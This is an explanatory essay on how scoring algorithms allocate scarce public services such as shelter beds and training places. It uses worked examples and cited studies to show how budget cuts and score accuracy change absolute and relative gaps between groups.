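# Efficiency and equity when algorithms allocate scarce public services

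## What do efficiency, equity and scarcity mean here?

Public agencies often have too few shelter beds, training courses or child welfare workers to meet demand. Many now use an algorithm to decide who comes first. Software gives each applicant a score, usually an estimate of need or risk, and staff work down the list until the places run out. Supporters say this ranking puts a limited budget where it does the most good. Critics say that the people who lose out come disproportionately from particular groups, that this gets worse as budgets shrink, and that some officials who announce efficiency have simply cut a service. The two sides disagree about whether an agency can have the efficiency without the unequal losses, and they make little progress partly because people on both sides use one word to mean several things.

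### Goods that run out

Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, use "public goods" to mean publicly funded goods or services, such as shelter beds or training places, that leave less for others when one person gets a share. Economists use the term for nearly the opposite, a good with the properties that Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Calabresi on Merit Goods*, lists as non-rivalry and non-exclusion. One person's use of such a good takes nothing away from anyone else's, and nobody can keep others from using it. Street lighting is a standard example. A shelter bed has neither property, because someone using it keeps others from using it and staff can turn people away.

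Shelter beds come closer to what the economist Richard Musgrave called "merit wants", needs so socially important that governments supply more than people would buy for themselves. His examples include basic education, food for children and housing for the poor. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi later gave a different reason for keeping some goods off the ordinary market, which is that many people find it intolerable for the rich to outbid the poor for them. On either view, price does not decide who gets the good, so the agency needs another rule.

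*From fair predictions to just decisions* describes an institution that has a fixed number of units of a good and must choose which of *n* candidates receive one. The good is scarce (there are too few units for everyone), indivisible (two people cannot split a unit), homogeneous (all units are alike) and rival (a unit given to one candidate is unavailable to the others). The number of units is the programme's capacity, meaning the number of people it can serve with its budget. Real services fit this description only roughly. Homelessness agencies, for instance, offer help of varying intensity, so staff choose what each household gets as well as whether it gets anything.

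### From a record to a place

Prioritization means ordering people or groups by a rule and serving them in that order or by set shares. When an algorithm does the ordering, a case passes through five steps: data, score, ranking, cutoff and service.

The agency begins with data, which may come from a questionnaire, a home visit or the files of other public bodies. Peru's household targeting system, SISFOH, checks administrative records against information from the field to estimate how poor each household is. Anything these sources omit cannot affect the result. According to IJNet's *Uncovering algorithmic harm in Peru's pension program*, a journalists' account of their investigation, SISFOH often misses extreme poverty in cities and overlooks the isolation of old age. Such omissions tend to last. Cordella and Gualdi, in *AI public value creation*, use "lock-in" to describe how a contestable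 definition of public value is built into technical infrastructure that officials then find difficult to change. Applicants also adapt to the data step. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, mentions reports that people seeking homelessness services in Los Angeles misstated their circumstances to get a better score.

Next, a formula turns the data into a number. Some formulas are simple point systems, such as the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that homelessness agencies have used to measure vulnerability despite doubts about its validity. Others are statistical models that developers fit to past cases to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as a pupil dropping out or a person remaining homeless for a long time.

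Someone has to decide what an allocation formula should measure, and Das distinguishes three options. Suppose a single number from 0 to 100 measured how well off a person is. With help, one applicant would rise from 10 to 20, a second from 40 to 70, and a third from 80 to 90. Under a rule of greatest need, the first applicant gets help. Das finds this rule in most of the American homelessness system and in transplants from deceased donors, where the sickest patients come first. Under a rule of best outcome, the third gets help, as when a selective public school admits the children who are already the strongest. Under a rule of greatest gain, the second gets help. Battlefield medics follow this rule when they pass over both the lightly wounded and those beyond saving.

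Risk scores usually measure need. Measuring gain also requires predicting how the same person would fare with the service, and agencies may have few records of some kinds of households receiving it. Das considers this problem particularly difficult.

Ranking puts the scores in order. An agency can rank individuals, or sort them into categories and rank those. Moon and Guha contrast two ways of serving categories. Under hierarchical prioritization, the agency serves the top category in full, then the next, until the places run out. Emergency departments and child welfare agencies often do this. Under weighted prioritization, every category gets a fixed share of the places, whatever its rank. Public housing authorities and vaccination campaigns have used such shares so that no group is left out entirely.

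The cutoff is the point in the order where the places run out. In a hierarchical system, everyone above it gets a place and no one below it does. If the cutoff falls inside a category, Moon and Guha assume that all its members have the same chance, which is the number of places left divided by the number of people in the category. With 30 places left for 120 people, each has one chance in four. A weighted system has no single cutoff. If a category of ten people receives eight places, each member has a chance of 0.8, while members of the next category have a different chance. In both systems, where a cutoff falls depends on capacity as well as on the score, so the same person with the same score can be above it one year and below it the next.

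Finally, groups can be compared by their receipt rates. A group's receipt rate is the share of its members who get the service. If half of a group is in a category that the agency serves in full and the other half is in a category where one person in five gets a place, the group's receipt rate is 0.6. The absolute gap between two groups is the difference between their receipt rates, and the relative gap is the ratio. Rates of 0.8 and 0.4 give an absolute gap of 40 percentage points and a relative gap of two.

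### What ranking replaces

Earlier methods also allocated places without a price. The oldest may be the fixed category, where a shelter admits families before single adults, or people fleeing domestic violence before other applicants. Anyone can understand such a rule and check whether staff followed it. But it treats everyone in a category alike, so it can't determine who gets a place when the category has more people than there are places.

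Caseworkers can consider details that forms leave out, but their judgements differ and sometimes follow values that the public would reject. Das recalls the Seattle committee that chose patients for dialysis in the 1960s, when there were far too few machines. Its members relied heavily on judgements of social worth, in which economic status counted for a great deal. Dutch municipal officials who allocate social care face a milder version of this problem. Many of those interviewed for *There for the safety net, not the dreams* wanted the people in greatest need to come first but struggled to define who those people were. One remarked that whether someone truly depends on support "is something we can certainly disagree on". Using a score requires an answer to that question but does not ensure that the answer is right.

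Queues and lotteries allocate services without judging people. Some American charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, fill their places in one of these ways. Moon and Guha grant that both methods are arguably fairer procedurally than ranking, since everyone faces the same procedure. But they add that ignoring need becomes hard to defend, ethically and politically, when some applicants need help much more than others. The public seems to share this view. In an experiment from *Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic*, participants rated several rules for allocating care, and scarcity lowered their approval of every rule. Approval of serving people in order of arrival fell most, by almost a full standard deviation, while approval of serving the most serious cases fell least and ended up highest. Participants were responding to imagined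 hospital scenarios, and people turned away from a real service might feel differently.

Algorithmic allocation still uses the older methods. Fixed categories serve as inputs or weights, caseworkers fill in the questionnaires, and giving everyone in the cutoff category an equal chance is a lottery.

### Three meanings of efficiency, two of equity

A "more efficient" public service could mean any of three things. Administrative efficiency means that each decision takes the agency less time or money. Targeting efficiency is the share of places that go to the people the programme is meant for. Fiscal saving is a cut in public spending, whatever happens to the service. Vendors and governments often conflate the three. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* questions a common example, the description of AI in government as "faster, cheaper and more accurate".

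Administrative efficiency can rise while targeting efficiency falls. In an invented example, a training programme has 100 places for people who have been out of work for a long time. Caseworkers interview every applicant, and 80 of the places go to the long-term unemployed. The agency then replaces the interviews with an online form that a computer scores. Each decision costs a tenth of what it did, but the form is easier for people with recent office experience, so only 60 places go to the long-term unemployed.

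Administrative efficiency and fiscal saving can also occur separately. If the agency spends the money it saves on interviews on extra places, its decisions are cheaper but its budget is unchanged. If the ministry instead halves the number of places while caseworkers still interview everyone, the state saves money, but no decision is cheaper and the cost of assessment per person who gets a place doubles.

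Targeting efficiency and fiscal saving are the easiest pair to confuse. A better score might raise the number of places going to the long-term unemployed from 80 to 90 out of 100 at the same budget. This improves targeting but saves no money. If the ministry instead cuts the programme to 50 places and the agency gives all of them to the long-term unemployed, targeting efficiency rises from 80 to 100 per cent, but the number of long-term unemployed people in training falls from 80 to 50. Publishing only the percentage would make this look like an improvement.

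That percentage counts only people in the programme, not those wrongly left out. Pulitzer Center's *MIDIS Creates a Channel To Report Errors* (2025) reports that thousands of elderly people in extreme poverty in Peru lost a state pension, Pension 65, because of errors in the household targeting system. If every remaining pensioner were poor, the programme's targeting efficiency would still look perfect. Moon and Guha see a related confusion in politics, where "doing more with less" can mean better allocation or, as with the cuts by the US Department of Government Efficiency in 2025, a smaller supply.

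Equity has two relevant meanings. Equity between groups means similar treatment or similar outcomes for groups defined by traits such as race, sex or district. Priority to the worst-off is the view that those in greatest need should come first, even if others would gain more. In organ transplantation, for example, Das notes that overall results might be better if surgeons operated on less sick patients earlier in their wait. The sickest usually still go first, partly because people do not want to live in a society that might abandon them.

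The two kinds of equity can conflict when need is unevenly spread. Imagine a city with two districts of equal size, where far more people in the northern district are in acute danger. If the shelters take the most endangered people first, most beds go to northerners, and a southerner has a much lower chance of getting one. If the city divides the beds equally between the districts, some southerners get a bed while northerners in greater danger sleep outside. The two kinds of equity don't always conflict, because a historically disadvantaged group often includes many of the people in greatest need, and a need-first rule then favours it. The extent of the conflict depends on who is in each category of need and whether the score has put people in the right one.

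### How much, and for whom

Somebody chose the number of places, which has so far been taken as given. *Tragic Choices* (Calabresi and Bobbitt, 1978) distinguishes first-order decisions, which settle how much of a scarce good to provide, from second-order decisions, which settle who gets what there is. The book is about goods whose distribution "entails great suffering or death" (quoted in Syrett, 2009, *Rationing and the Problem of Legitimacy*), and its model case is the dialysis machine. The Seattle committee, which had a few machines and many patients, made second-order decisions. In 1972 the US Congress made a first-order decision when it extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to nearly everyone with kidney failure. After that there was much less need to choose among patients.

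Unlike rationing dialysis machines, allocating places on a training course is not a matter of life and death, and few allocation decisions in public services are. Syrett argues that, for Calabresi and Bobbitt, a choice is tragic because it involves a conflict of values that nobody can reconcile, whatever the subject matter. The distinction between "how much" and "for whom" doesn't require even such a conflict, and applies wherever there is a supply and a list of applicants.

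Health policy analysts call the two levels macroallocation, such as how many beds for open-heart surgery a region will have, and microallocation, which is who gets the surgery. In *Introduction to Rationing* (1992), Marmor and Blustein warned about how commentators talk of scarcity. They distinguished true scarcity, such as one transplantable organ for two patients, from a shortage that different arrangements could end, such as a month's wait for a routine scan on one mammography machine. Commentators at the time called Oregon's rationing plan sadly inevitable. Marmor and Blustein objected that it seemed inevitable because of a fixed budget for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and not because anyone had proved the state too poor to provide decent care. They acknowledged that changing a budget is not easy, but said that a limit someone set is open to argument in a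 way that a shortage of organs is not.

A ranking algorithm makes only second-order decisions. Even a perfect ranking of applicants does not determine whether to serve 50 of them or 500. Moon and Guha similarly write that these tools mainly address the question of "who". But if an agency has no fixed number of places and grants a benefit to everyone whose score passes a set mark, changing the formula or the mark changes how many people qualify. Whoever chose the mark has then made a first-order decision, perhaps while thinking of it as a technical setting.

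Calabresi and Bobbitt doubted that any single method could settle such choices for good. According to the Kirkus review of *Tragic Choices*, they found markets, accountable political bodies, lotteries and custom each untenable alone, and concluded that societies tend to cycle through adopting a method, coming to reject what it does to their values, and reforming it. Desmarais-Tremblay reads Calabresi as saying that the resulting mixed arrangements also keep the hardest choices out of direct public view.

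The American economist Arthur Okun gave the classic statement of the trade-off between efficiency and equality in *Equality and Efficiency* (1975), which compares redistribution to carrying water in a leaky bucket. Okun imagined a tax averaging $4,000 on each family in the richest 5 per cent, to pay for grants to the poorest fifth. The poorest fifth has four times as many families, so each should receive $1,000. If a tenth leaks out, each gets $900; if 99 per cent leaks out, each gets $10. Okun asked readers how much leakage they would accept before they called the transfer off. Reed College's *Arthur Okun and the "Leaky Bucket"* (2016) lists the book's leaks as administrative costs, weaker incentives to work, lower saving and investment, and a possible stigma on getting rich.

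Okun uses efficiency to mean an economy's total output, which differs from all three kinds above. Of the leaks, only administration has a direct counterpart in a ranking system. An agency that ranks applicants takes nothing from the rich at that moment, because it is dividing a fixed number of places among people who mostly have little. Benefit is lost when a place goes to someone who gains less from it than another applicant would have. Okun's question then becomes how much total benefit one would give up for a more equal division.

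### A programme with 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a programme that gives each of them one place or none. Half belong to group A and half to group B, which could be two districts or two ethnic groups. Each applicant has a high, medium or low need for the service.

| Need | Group A | Group B | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Medium | 150 | 150 | 300 |
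| Low | 210 | 290 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The groups are the same size, but group A has more of the people in high need and group B has more of those in low need. Medium need is evenly split. The table shows applicants' actual need, which a score may or may not detect. It leaves out capacity, which depends on a budget. A ministry can raise or lower capacity without any change in the 1,000 applicants.

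## What does a budget cut do to the gaps between groups?

In this example, the agency scores all 1,000 applicants in the table above correctly. The ministry first pays for 500 places, then for 200, then for 100. The applicants and their ranking stay the same, so any change in the gap between group A and group B comes only from the number of places.

### A strict order under a shrinking budget

Under hierarchical prioritization, an applicant's chance of a place depends on three numbers. Call the number of places *K*, the number of people in the applicant's own category *n*, and the number of people in all higher categories *H*. In Moon and Guha's formula the chance is:

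- 1, if *H* + *n* is no larger than *K*
- (*K* − *H*) / *n*, if *K* lies between *H* and *H* + *n*
- 0, if *H* is at least as large as *K*

With 300 places, for example, all 200 people in high need get one. The remaining 100 places go to the 300 people in medium need, who each have a one-in-three chance, and people in low need get none. A group's receipt rate is the average of its members' chances.

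| Places | Group A receipt rate | Group B receipt rate | Absolute gap | Relative gap | High-need people with a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 58% | 42% | 16 points | 1.38 | 200 of 200 |
| 200 | 28% | 12% | 16 points | 2.33 | 200 of 200 |
| 100 | 14% | 6% | 8 points | 2.33 | 100 of 200 |

The cut from 500 places to 200 falls entirely on people in medium need, who are split evenly between the two groups. Each group loses 150 places and its receipt rate falls by 30 percentage points, so the difference between the rates stays at 16 points. But because group B started with a lower rate, it loses 71% of its places while group A loses 52%, and the ratio of group A's rate to group B's rises from 1.38 to 2.33. The cut from 200 to 100 falls on people in high need. Group A loses 70 places and group B loses 30, which is half of what each had, so the ratio stays the same and the absolute gap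 halves. Schield's *Statistical Literacy* gives the general condition that a ratio of two rates stays the same only if both rates change by the same percentage.

Moon and Guha also calculate that one extra place raises a group's receipt rate by the group's share of the cutoff category, divided by the size of the group. The absolute gap therefore changes at a constant rate as places are cut. That rate can change, and the gap can start to grow or shrink, where the cutoff passes from one category to the next or one group's receipt rate overtakes the other's. With a place for all 1,000 applicants there is no gap. Cutting from 1,000 to 500 takes places from people in low need, 290 of them in group B and 210 in group A, and opens a gap of 16 points. The gap holds steady down to 200 places, then shrinks towards zero as both receipt rates do.

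A rise in demand can have the same effect as a budget cut. If the programme has 300 places and 30 more people in high need apply, the places left for the medium category fall from 100 to 70, and each person in it has a 23% chance of a place instead of 33%. Everyone in high need still gets a place. Under a strict priority order, the lower categories lose places whenever demand rises in a higher one, whether or not the ministry has changed the budget.

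### When a group's rate is close to zero

The ratio can also change much more abruptly than this. If the high-need category instead held 200 people from group A and only 5 from group B, 205 places would serve 40% of group A and 1% of group B, a ratio of 40. Ten more places, split evenly between the groups, would raise the rates to 41% and 2%. The absolute gap would stay at 39 points, but the ratio would fall to 20.5. A ministry that then cut those ten places, less than 5% of the total, would roughly double the ratio.

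The rates in this example come from Moon and Guha. They report the logarithm of the ratio, which treats a group that is twice as likely to get a place and a group that is half as likely as equally far from parity (0.69 and −0.69). On that scale, the small change in budget moves the gap from 3.02 to 3.69. The gap jumps because the calculation divides by a number near zero, so a change of one percentage point doubles or halves the ratio. If one group gets no places at all, the log ratio is undefined, and Moon and Guha warn against interpreting any figure a computer produces in that case.

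They call such disparities explosive and write that the gaps can become arbitrarily large as resources become scarce, but their algebra supports a narrower claim. Once the budget is so low that only the top category gets places, the ratio equals the share of group A that is in the top category divided by the share of group B that is in it. In the running example that is 28% over 12%, or 2.33, whether there are 200 places or two. The make-up of the top category therefore limits how far a cut can push the ratio, and the limit is very high only if one group is almost absent from that category.

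A continuous score has no top category, so it has no such limit. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with averages half a standard deviation apart. When the agency serves 20% of the higher-scoring group, members of that group are 2.2 times as likely to get a place as members of the other. When it serves 5%, they are about three times as likely, and at 1% more than four times. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) derives the general result that the ratio grows without limit as the number of places falls toward zero, and grows faster if the score is more accurate.

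### Fixed shares

Weighted prioritization avoids most of this. If a category of *n* people has weight *w*, and the weights add up to 1, each member has a chance of *wK* / *n* of getting one of the *K* places, up to a maximum of 1. If the weights are 0.5 for high need, 0.3 for medium and 0.2 for low, an agency with 200 places sets aside 100, 60 and 40 of them respectively, so the chances are 50%, 20% and 8%.

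| Places | Group A receipt rate | Group B receipt rate | Absolute gap | Relative gap | High-need people with a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 51.4% | 38.6% | 12.8 points | 1.33 | 200 of 200 |
| 200 | 23.4% | 16.6% | 6.7 points | 1.40 | 100 of 200 |
| 100 | 11.7% | 8.3% | 3.4 points | 1.40 | 50 of 200 |

Every person's chance is proportional to *K* until some category has a place for every member, which happens here at 400 places. Within that range, a cut lowers both groups' chances by the same percentage, so the ratio between them stays at 1.40. In the 500-place row, the high-need share is 250 places for 200 people. Moon and Guha assume that the agency leaves the 50 spare places empty, though they acknowledge that many real systems would give them to other people.

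The smaller ratio comes with fewer places for people in high need, as the last column shows. With 200 places, the strict order gives one to everybody in high need, while fixed shares leave 100 of those people without and give those places to applicants who need them less. Fixed shares raise group B's overall rate from 12% to 16.6%, but the number of its high-need members with a place drops from 60 to 30. With 100 places, fixed shares reach only half as many people in high need as the strict order does.

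Under either rule, members of groups A and B with the same need have the same chance of a place, so the whole gap arises because more of group A is in high need. The strict order is therefore better for the worst-off, and the fixed shares are better for equity between groups. The cut makes this conflict more serious, because both rules serve the same 200 high-need people at 500 places, but at 200 places the strict order serves 100 more of them than the fixed shares do.

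### Families and refugees in Toronto

Moon and Guha simulated both rules on counts of Toronto's shelter population from October 2024. The counts separate families from single adults, and refugee claimants from everyone else. The family-first rule houses every family before any single adult. The fixed-share rule reserves 70% of the places for families and 30% for single adults, weights that Moon and Guha chose arbitrarily. With 468 places, enough for 5% of the shelter population, the family-first rule houses 5.5% of refugee claimants and 4.4% of everyone else. The difference is about one percentage point, but it makes a refugee claimant 26% more likely to get housing (the rates are rounded). The fixed-share rule cuts this advantage to 13%.

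Neither rule mentions refugee status. Refugees are more likely to get housing because a larger proportion of them are in families. Since only families get housing at this level of supply, the 26% gap comes from the ratio of the proportion of refugees in families to the proportion of non-refugees in families. The gap would be the same with 100 places. If the city built enough housing for all the families, the gap would start to shrink once single adults began to get homes.

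The illustration calculates outcomes from real counts and does not record who actually got housing. It assumes a strict family-first rule, a single round of allocation and no discretion for caseworkers. Moon and Guha say that in practice such factors could make the disparities larger or smaller. The simulation does show that a rule can favour a group without mentioning it, by an amount that looks trivial in percentage points but considerable as a ratio.

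Moon and Guha associate the percentage points with the policymaker and the ratio with the person in the shelter, who compares their own chances with other people's. They connect this with Joanne Passaro's ethnography of homelessness, which placed single men last at every level of housing support. The argument is plausible, but they did not ask shelter users how they judge their chances. A related experiment points the other way. In *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, participants saw the death rates of two populations before and after an imaginary health programme and said whether inequality had grown. Those who saw only the raw rates tended to give answers that matched the absolute gap. When the absolute and relative gaps moved in opposite directions, participants who also saw the relative gap were more likely to change their estimate than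 participants who also saw the absolute one. These were outside observers judging mortality, so the experiment does not settle how it feels to be refused a bed. It does suggest that people don't automatically think in ratios, but that seeing a ratio can change their judgment.

### Counting refusals

If we compare the people who are turned away instead of those who get places, each cut in the running example brings the groups closer together. With 500 places, the agency turns away 42% of group A and 58% of group B, so a member of group B is 1.38 times as likely to go without. With 200 places, the refusal rates are 72% and 88%, a ratio of 1.22. With 100 places, they are 86% and 94%, a ratio of 1.09.

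James Scanlan, a lawyer in Washington, has written about this pattern since 1987. As an outcome becomes rarer, the relative difference between two groups' rates of experiencing it tends to grow, and the relative difference between their rates of avoiding it tends to shrink. Others have called this Scanlan's rule, a name that Schield traces to a 2008 article on British health targets. A budget cut makes getting a place rarer and going without more common, so the relative gap in getting a place tends to grow while the relative gap in going without tends to shrink.

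The ratio between groups can also rise when officials make a bad outcome rarer. Schield describes how public schools in St. Paul, Minnesota, trained teachers in racial equity and narrowed the list of offences that led to suspension. Suspensions fell among both black and white pupils, but the ratio of the black rate to the white rate rose from 6.2 to 7.6. Someone looking only at the ratio would have concluded that the reform had backfired.

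The clearest illustration in *Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan, 2014) compares four imaginary employers hiring from the same labour market. Each has an advantaged and a disadvantaged group of candidates, whose average scores differ by half a standard deviation. The employers differ only in how many people they hire. The table's rows, read from top to bottom, could equally describe one training programme as its budget shrinks.

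| Hire rate, advantaged group | Hire rate, disadvantaged group | Ratio of hire rates | Ratio of rejection rates | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63.4% | 1.26 | 1.83 | 16.6 points |
| 70% | 51.0% | 1.37 | 1.63 | 19.0 points |
| 40% | 22.6% | 1.77 | 1.29 | 17.4 points |
| 20% | 9.0% | 2.22 | 1.14 | 11.0 points |

The last employer looks the most biased by the ratio of hire rates and the least biased by the ratio of rejection rates. The employer in the second row looks the most biased by the absolute gap. Scanlan considers it absurd to say that an employer is both more biased in hiring and less biased in rejecting, since every decision to hire one candidate is also a decision about the others. He also rejects the view, common among health researchers, that choosing between the measures is a value judgement. He thinks there is a single correct answer, which is how strong the forces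 are that make the groups' rates differ, and that a sound measure must not change when only the cutoff moves. He proposes estimating the distance between the groups' averages from their two rates, which gives half a standard deviation in all four rows.

Scanlan's argument is strong if the question is about causes. When a ministry cuts places and the ratio of receipt rates rises from 1.38 to 2.33, an auditor should not infer that the score has become more biased, because in the running example the score has not changed. But people also look at gaps to learn what happened to the applicants, and a measure that a cut cannot affect, such as the distance between the averages, is of little use for that. It would not show the fall in group B's receipt rate from 42% to 12%. For this purpose, the choice between measures does depend on what one cares about, and Scanlan's objection to value judgements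 does not apply.

### How reliable is the pattern?

Scanlan calls his rule a tendency, and *Risk ratios and Scanlan's HRX* (Thomas and Hettmansperger, 2017) proves when it holds. The advantaged group must make up a larger share of the people at each higher level of the scale. The running example meets this condition, because group A makes up 42% of applicants with low need, 50% with medium need and 70% with high need. The ratio of receipt rates therefore cannot fall as the number of places shrinks.

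If both groups' scores follow bell curves, the rule holds across the whole scale only when the curves have the same width. If the widths differ even slightly, a deep enough cut can change which group the ranking favours, as well as the size of the gap. In an example from Thomas and Hettmansperger, one group has an average score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other has an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.1. Suppose these are scores of need. While the programme is large, the group with the higher average has the higher receipt rate. The rates are equal when the agency can serve only about 16% of each group. After further cuts, the group with the lower average has the higher rate, because its wider curve puts more of its members among the highest scores.

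Real data show the same regularity, with exceptions. *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* (Houweling, Kunst and colleagues, 2007) compared the poorest and richest 40% of the population in 43 low- and middle-income countries on deaths among children under five, immunization, antenatal visits and skilled help at birth. Where care was scarce, the ratio between rich and poor tended to be large. The absolute gap was small where almost nobody or almost everybody had care, and largest in between. In Brazil, poor women were over 20 times as likely as rich women to give birth without skilled help, but rich women were only 1.38 times as likely to have it.

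Part of this is unavoidable. If a population is half rich and half poor and 90% of it gets a service, the most unequal split possible is 100% against 80%, so the ratio cannot exceed 1.25 or the absolute gap 20 points. The ratio has no such cap at low coverage. Countries with similar coverage also differed a good deal. Malawi and Peru both had skilled help at about 55% of births, but the absolute gap was 23 points in Malawi and 60 in Peru. Houweling and colleagues conclude that either measure can be informative when comparing places with similar overall levels. They also dispute Scanlan's suggestion that larger ratios are close to inevitable when an outcome becomes rare, since Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan combined fairly low child mortality with small ratios. Their study compares countries at one time and doesn't follow a programme through a cut, so it supports the general shape of the curves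 more than any forecast for an agency.

In the running example, with two groups of 500, the gap is largest if group A takes every place. That maximum is 100 points with 500 places, 40 with 200 and 20 with 100. The actual gaps of 16, 16 and 8 points are 16%, 40% and 40% of those maximums. Judged this way, the first cut made the division more lopsided and the second did not. The ratio of receipt rates gives the same result.

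### Gained or lost, compared with what?

Receipt rates count every place in a program as equal. When services vary in intensity and households respond to them differently, someone has to choose a baseline for each household's outcome. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, studied this with records from a regional homeless system that offered emergency shelter, rapid rehousing and transitional housing. They measured benefit as the estimated probability that a household would leave homelessness successfully. A household's improvement is how much higher that probability is under the service it received than under the service that would help it least, and its regret is how much lower it is than under the service that would help it most.

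They proved that for any allocation, the difference between two groups in improvement and their difference in regret (how far each falls short of its best outcome) add up to a fixed number, which is the difference in how much the groups could gain at most. As an invented example, suppose the best service would raise the success rate of households with children by 40 points and of households without children by 20, but the actual allocation raises them by 25 and 15. Households with children improve by 10 points more, but they fall 15 points short of their best outcome while the others fall 5 short, so their regret is 10 points higher. If a cut then halves the benefit to both groups, the gap in improvement narrows from 10 points to 5, and the gap in regret grows from 10 to 15. The sum is 20 before and after, so in a case like this a cut that narrows one gap has to widen the other by the same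 amount.

In the actual records, the two measures gave opposite answers about whether the system had favoured households with or without children.

### Services where more money buys speed

Moon and Guha's model has a fixed number of places, and whoever misses the cutoff gets nothing. Many public services, such as street sweeping and restaurant inspections, instead reach everyone eventually, and a smaller budget means a longer wait. Singh, Kanich and Kash (2026) cover both situations in *Effect of Resources on the Efficiency-Fairness Tradeoff for Allocation Problems*. They compare the most efficient way of dividing a budget between groups with the fairest way, and examine how the difference between the two changes with the budget.

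In the first situation, benefit is proportional to resources. If each unit of a resource produces two units of benefit in group 1 and one in group 2, the efficient division gives everything to group 1. The fair division equalizes benefit, so group 2 gets two thirds of the resource. With six units to divide, the efficient benefits are 12 and 0, and the fair ones are 4 and 4. With three units, the efficient benefits are 6 and 0, and the fair ones are 2 and 2. Halving the budget therefore halves the inequality under the efficient division, from 12 to 6, and the total benefit lost by dividing fairly, from 4 to 2. That loss is a third of the efficient total at either budget.

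In the second situation, returns diminish. Each group has a fixed amount of work to do, and the time it takes is inversely proportional to the resources. If a city with one street sweeper buys a second, residents wait half as long for a clean street, but a third machine shortens the remaining wait by only a third. If group 1 again uses each unit twice as effectively, and the city divides ten units to minimize the average time, group 1's work takes 0.12 days and group 2's takes 0.17. Cutting the budget to five units raises the times to 0.24 and 0.34 days, which doubles the absolute gap. With enough resources, the efficient and fair divisions both finish so quickly that the choice between them hardly matters, but a cut makes it matter more.

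The ratio between the two times is 1.41 at both budgets. Singh and colleagues explain this with a property called homogeneity. A function is homogeneous if multiplying all its inputs by some number *s* multiplies its output by a power of *s*. When each group's wait has this form, a change in the budget multiplies both waits by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. A budget cut of any size therefore leaves relative measures of the gap between groups unchanged.

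Singh and colleagues advise against comparing groups by the ratio of their costs when budgets can change. In their example, a grant for street sweeping cuts the time between cleanings from two days to six hours in one region and from one day to three hours in another. If the grant ran out, the gap between the regions would grow from three hours back to a full day, but the ratio would still be two. A ratio of benefits can also hide the gap. Two days and one day of dirty streets in a 30-day month are 28 and 29 clean days, which makes the regions look almost equal. Singh and colleagues find the absolute gap more robust because it is the same whether one counts clean days or dirty ones, but they say it is harder to interpret when the units of benefit have no plain meaning.

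They checked these predictions against more than 18,000 food inspections that Chicago's health department carried out between 2011 and 2014. The department had developed a model that predicts which restaurants are likely to have critical violations, the kind most likely to cause illness, so that inspectors could visit those first. In the department's own test, inspections in this order found violations about seven days earlier on average than the usual schedule. Some inspectors are stricter than others, and earlier work by Singh and others had found that the model had partly learned to predict who was inspecting. Strict inspectors were more common in some parts of the city, so other parts had to wait longer.

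For the new study, Singh and colleagues simulated the model's schedule and a fairer one, which ignores the inspectors' identity, with between 2 and 35 inspectors. They measured the average number of days before an inspector reached the restaurants with critical violations in each of nine regions. As the number of inspectors grew, the two schedules became more similar in both average delay and absolute inequality between regions. Most of the improvement came with the first ten or so inspectors. The relative inequality in delays hardly changed at any staffing level, as the theory predicts. When they converted the delays into a benefit and used the ratio of benefits instead, the system looked quite fair with only a few inspectors.

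The simulation, run in the other direction, implies that cutting an already small inspectorate would sharply widen the absolute differences in delay between regions, and that the ratio of delays alone would not show this. It spread inspections evenly over the inspectors, though the result held when the number of daily inspections varied at random. But the total number of inspections was fixed, so fewer staff could only mean later visits. An inspectorate that drops the lowest-ranked restaurants from its list would be closer to the shelter beds case.

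Below 200 places, the running example behaves like the first of the two situations. The agency is then serving people of equal need, each place does about as much good as the last, and halving the number of places halves the absolute gap without changing the ratio. Between 500 and 200 places, neither of Singh and colleagues' cases fits, because their results assume that a change in budget scales both groups' shares by the same factor. Under a strict order, the agency takes places from the lowest-ranked people first, so the ratio changes in that range.

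### What holds on every measure

If the ranking stays fixed, a cut raises no applicant's chance of a place and lowers each group's receipt rate. The harm to an applicant does not depend on any comparison between groups. In the running example, 300 people in medium need lose their places in the first cut, 150 from each group, and 100 people in high need lose theirs in the second, 70 of them from group A.

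Whether the gap has grown depends on how it is measured. The absolute gap shows how many more members of group B would have a place if their group had group A's receipt rate, which is 80 people at 16 points and 40 at 8 points. The ratio of receipt rates compares the chances of an applicant from each group before they know the result. The ratio of refusal rates becomes almost useless when places are very scarce, because it approaches 1 in any programme that turns nearly everyone away. With ten places for the 1,000 applicants, it would be 1.008.

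This leaves room for selective reporting. A ministry that cut the programme from 200 places to 100 could truthfully announce that it had halved the gap between the groups. A critic of the cut from 500 to 200 could truthfully say that group A's advantage had risen from 38% to 133%. Neither figure would show how many places were cut. If the agency publishes the number of places and each group's receipt rate, anyone can calculate all of the measures.

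## Does a more accurate algorithm widen those gaps?

The calculations so far assumed that the agency scores everyone correctly, and changed only the number of places. Real scores contain errors, which developers work to reduce. Moon, Guha and Matthew Tamura argue in *The Accuracy Trap* that these errors have the useful side effect of letting in some members of groups that a precise ranking would mostly turn away, and that this matters most when places are scarce.

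### How noise narrows a gap

The model has two groups, A and B, whose true need follows bell curves of the same width. Group A's average need is higher by Δ, measured in standard deviations. The agency can't observe need directly, so it uses a score that mixes need with random noise:

score = ρ × need + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

Fidelity, written ρ, is the correlation between score and need within each group. When ρ = 1, the score equals the person's need, and when ρ = 0, the ranking is random. In between, noise shrinks the gap between the groups' average scores from Δ to ρΔ but leaves the spread within each group unchanged.

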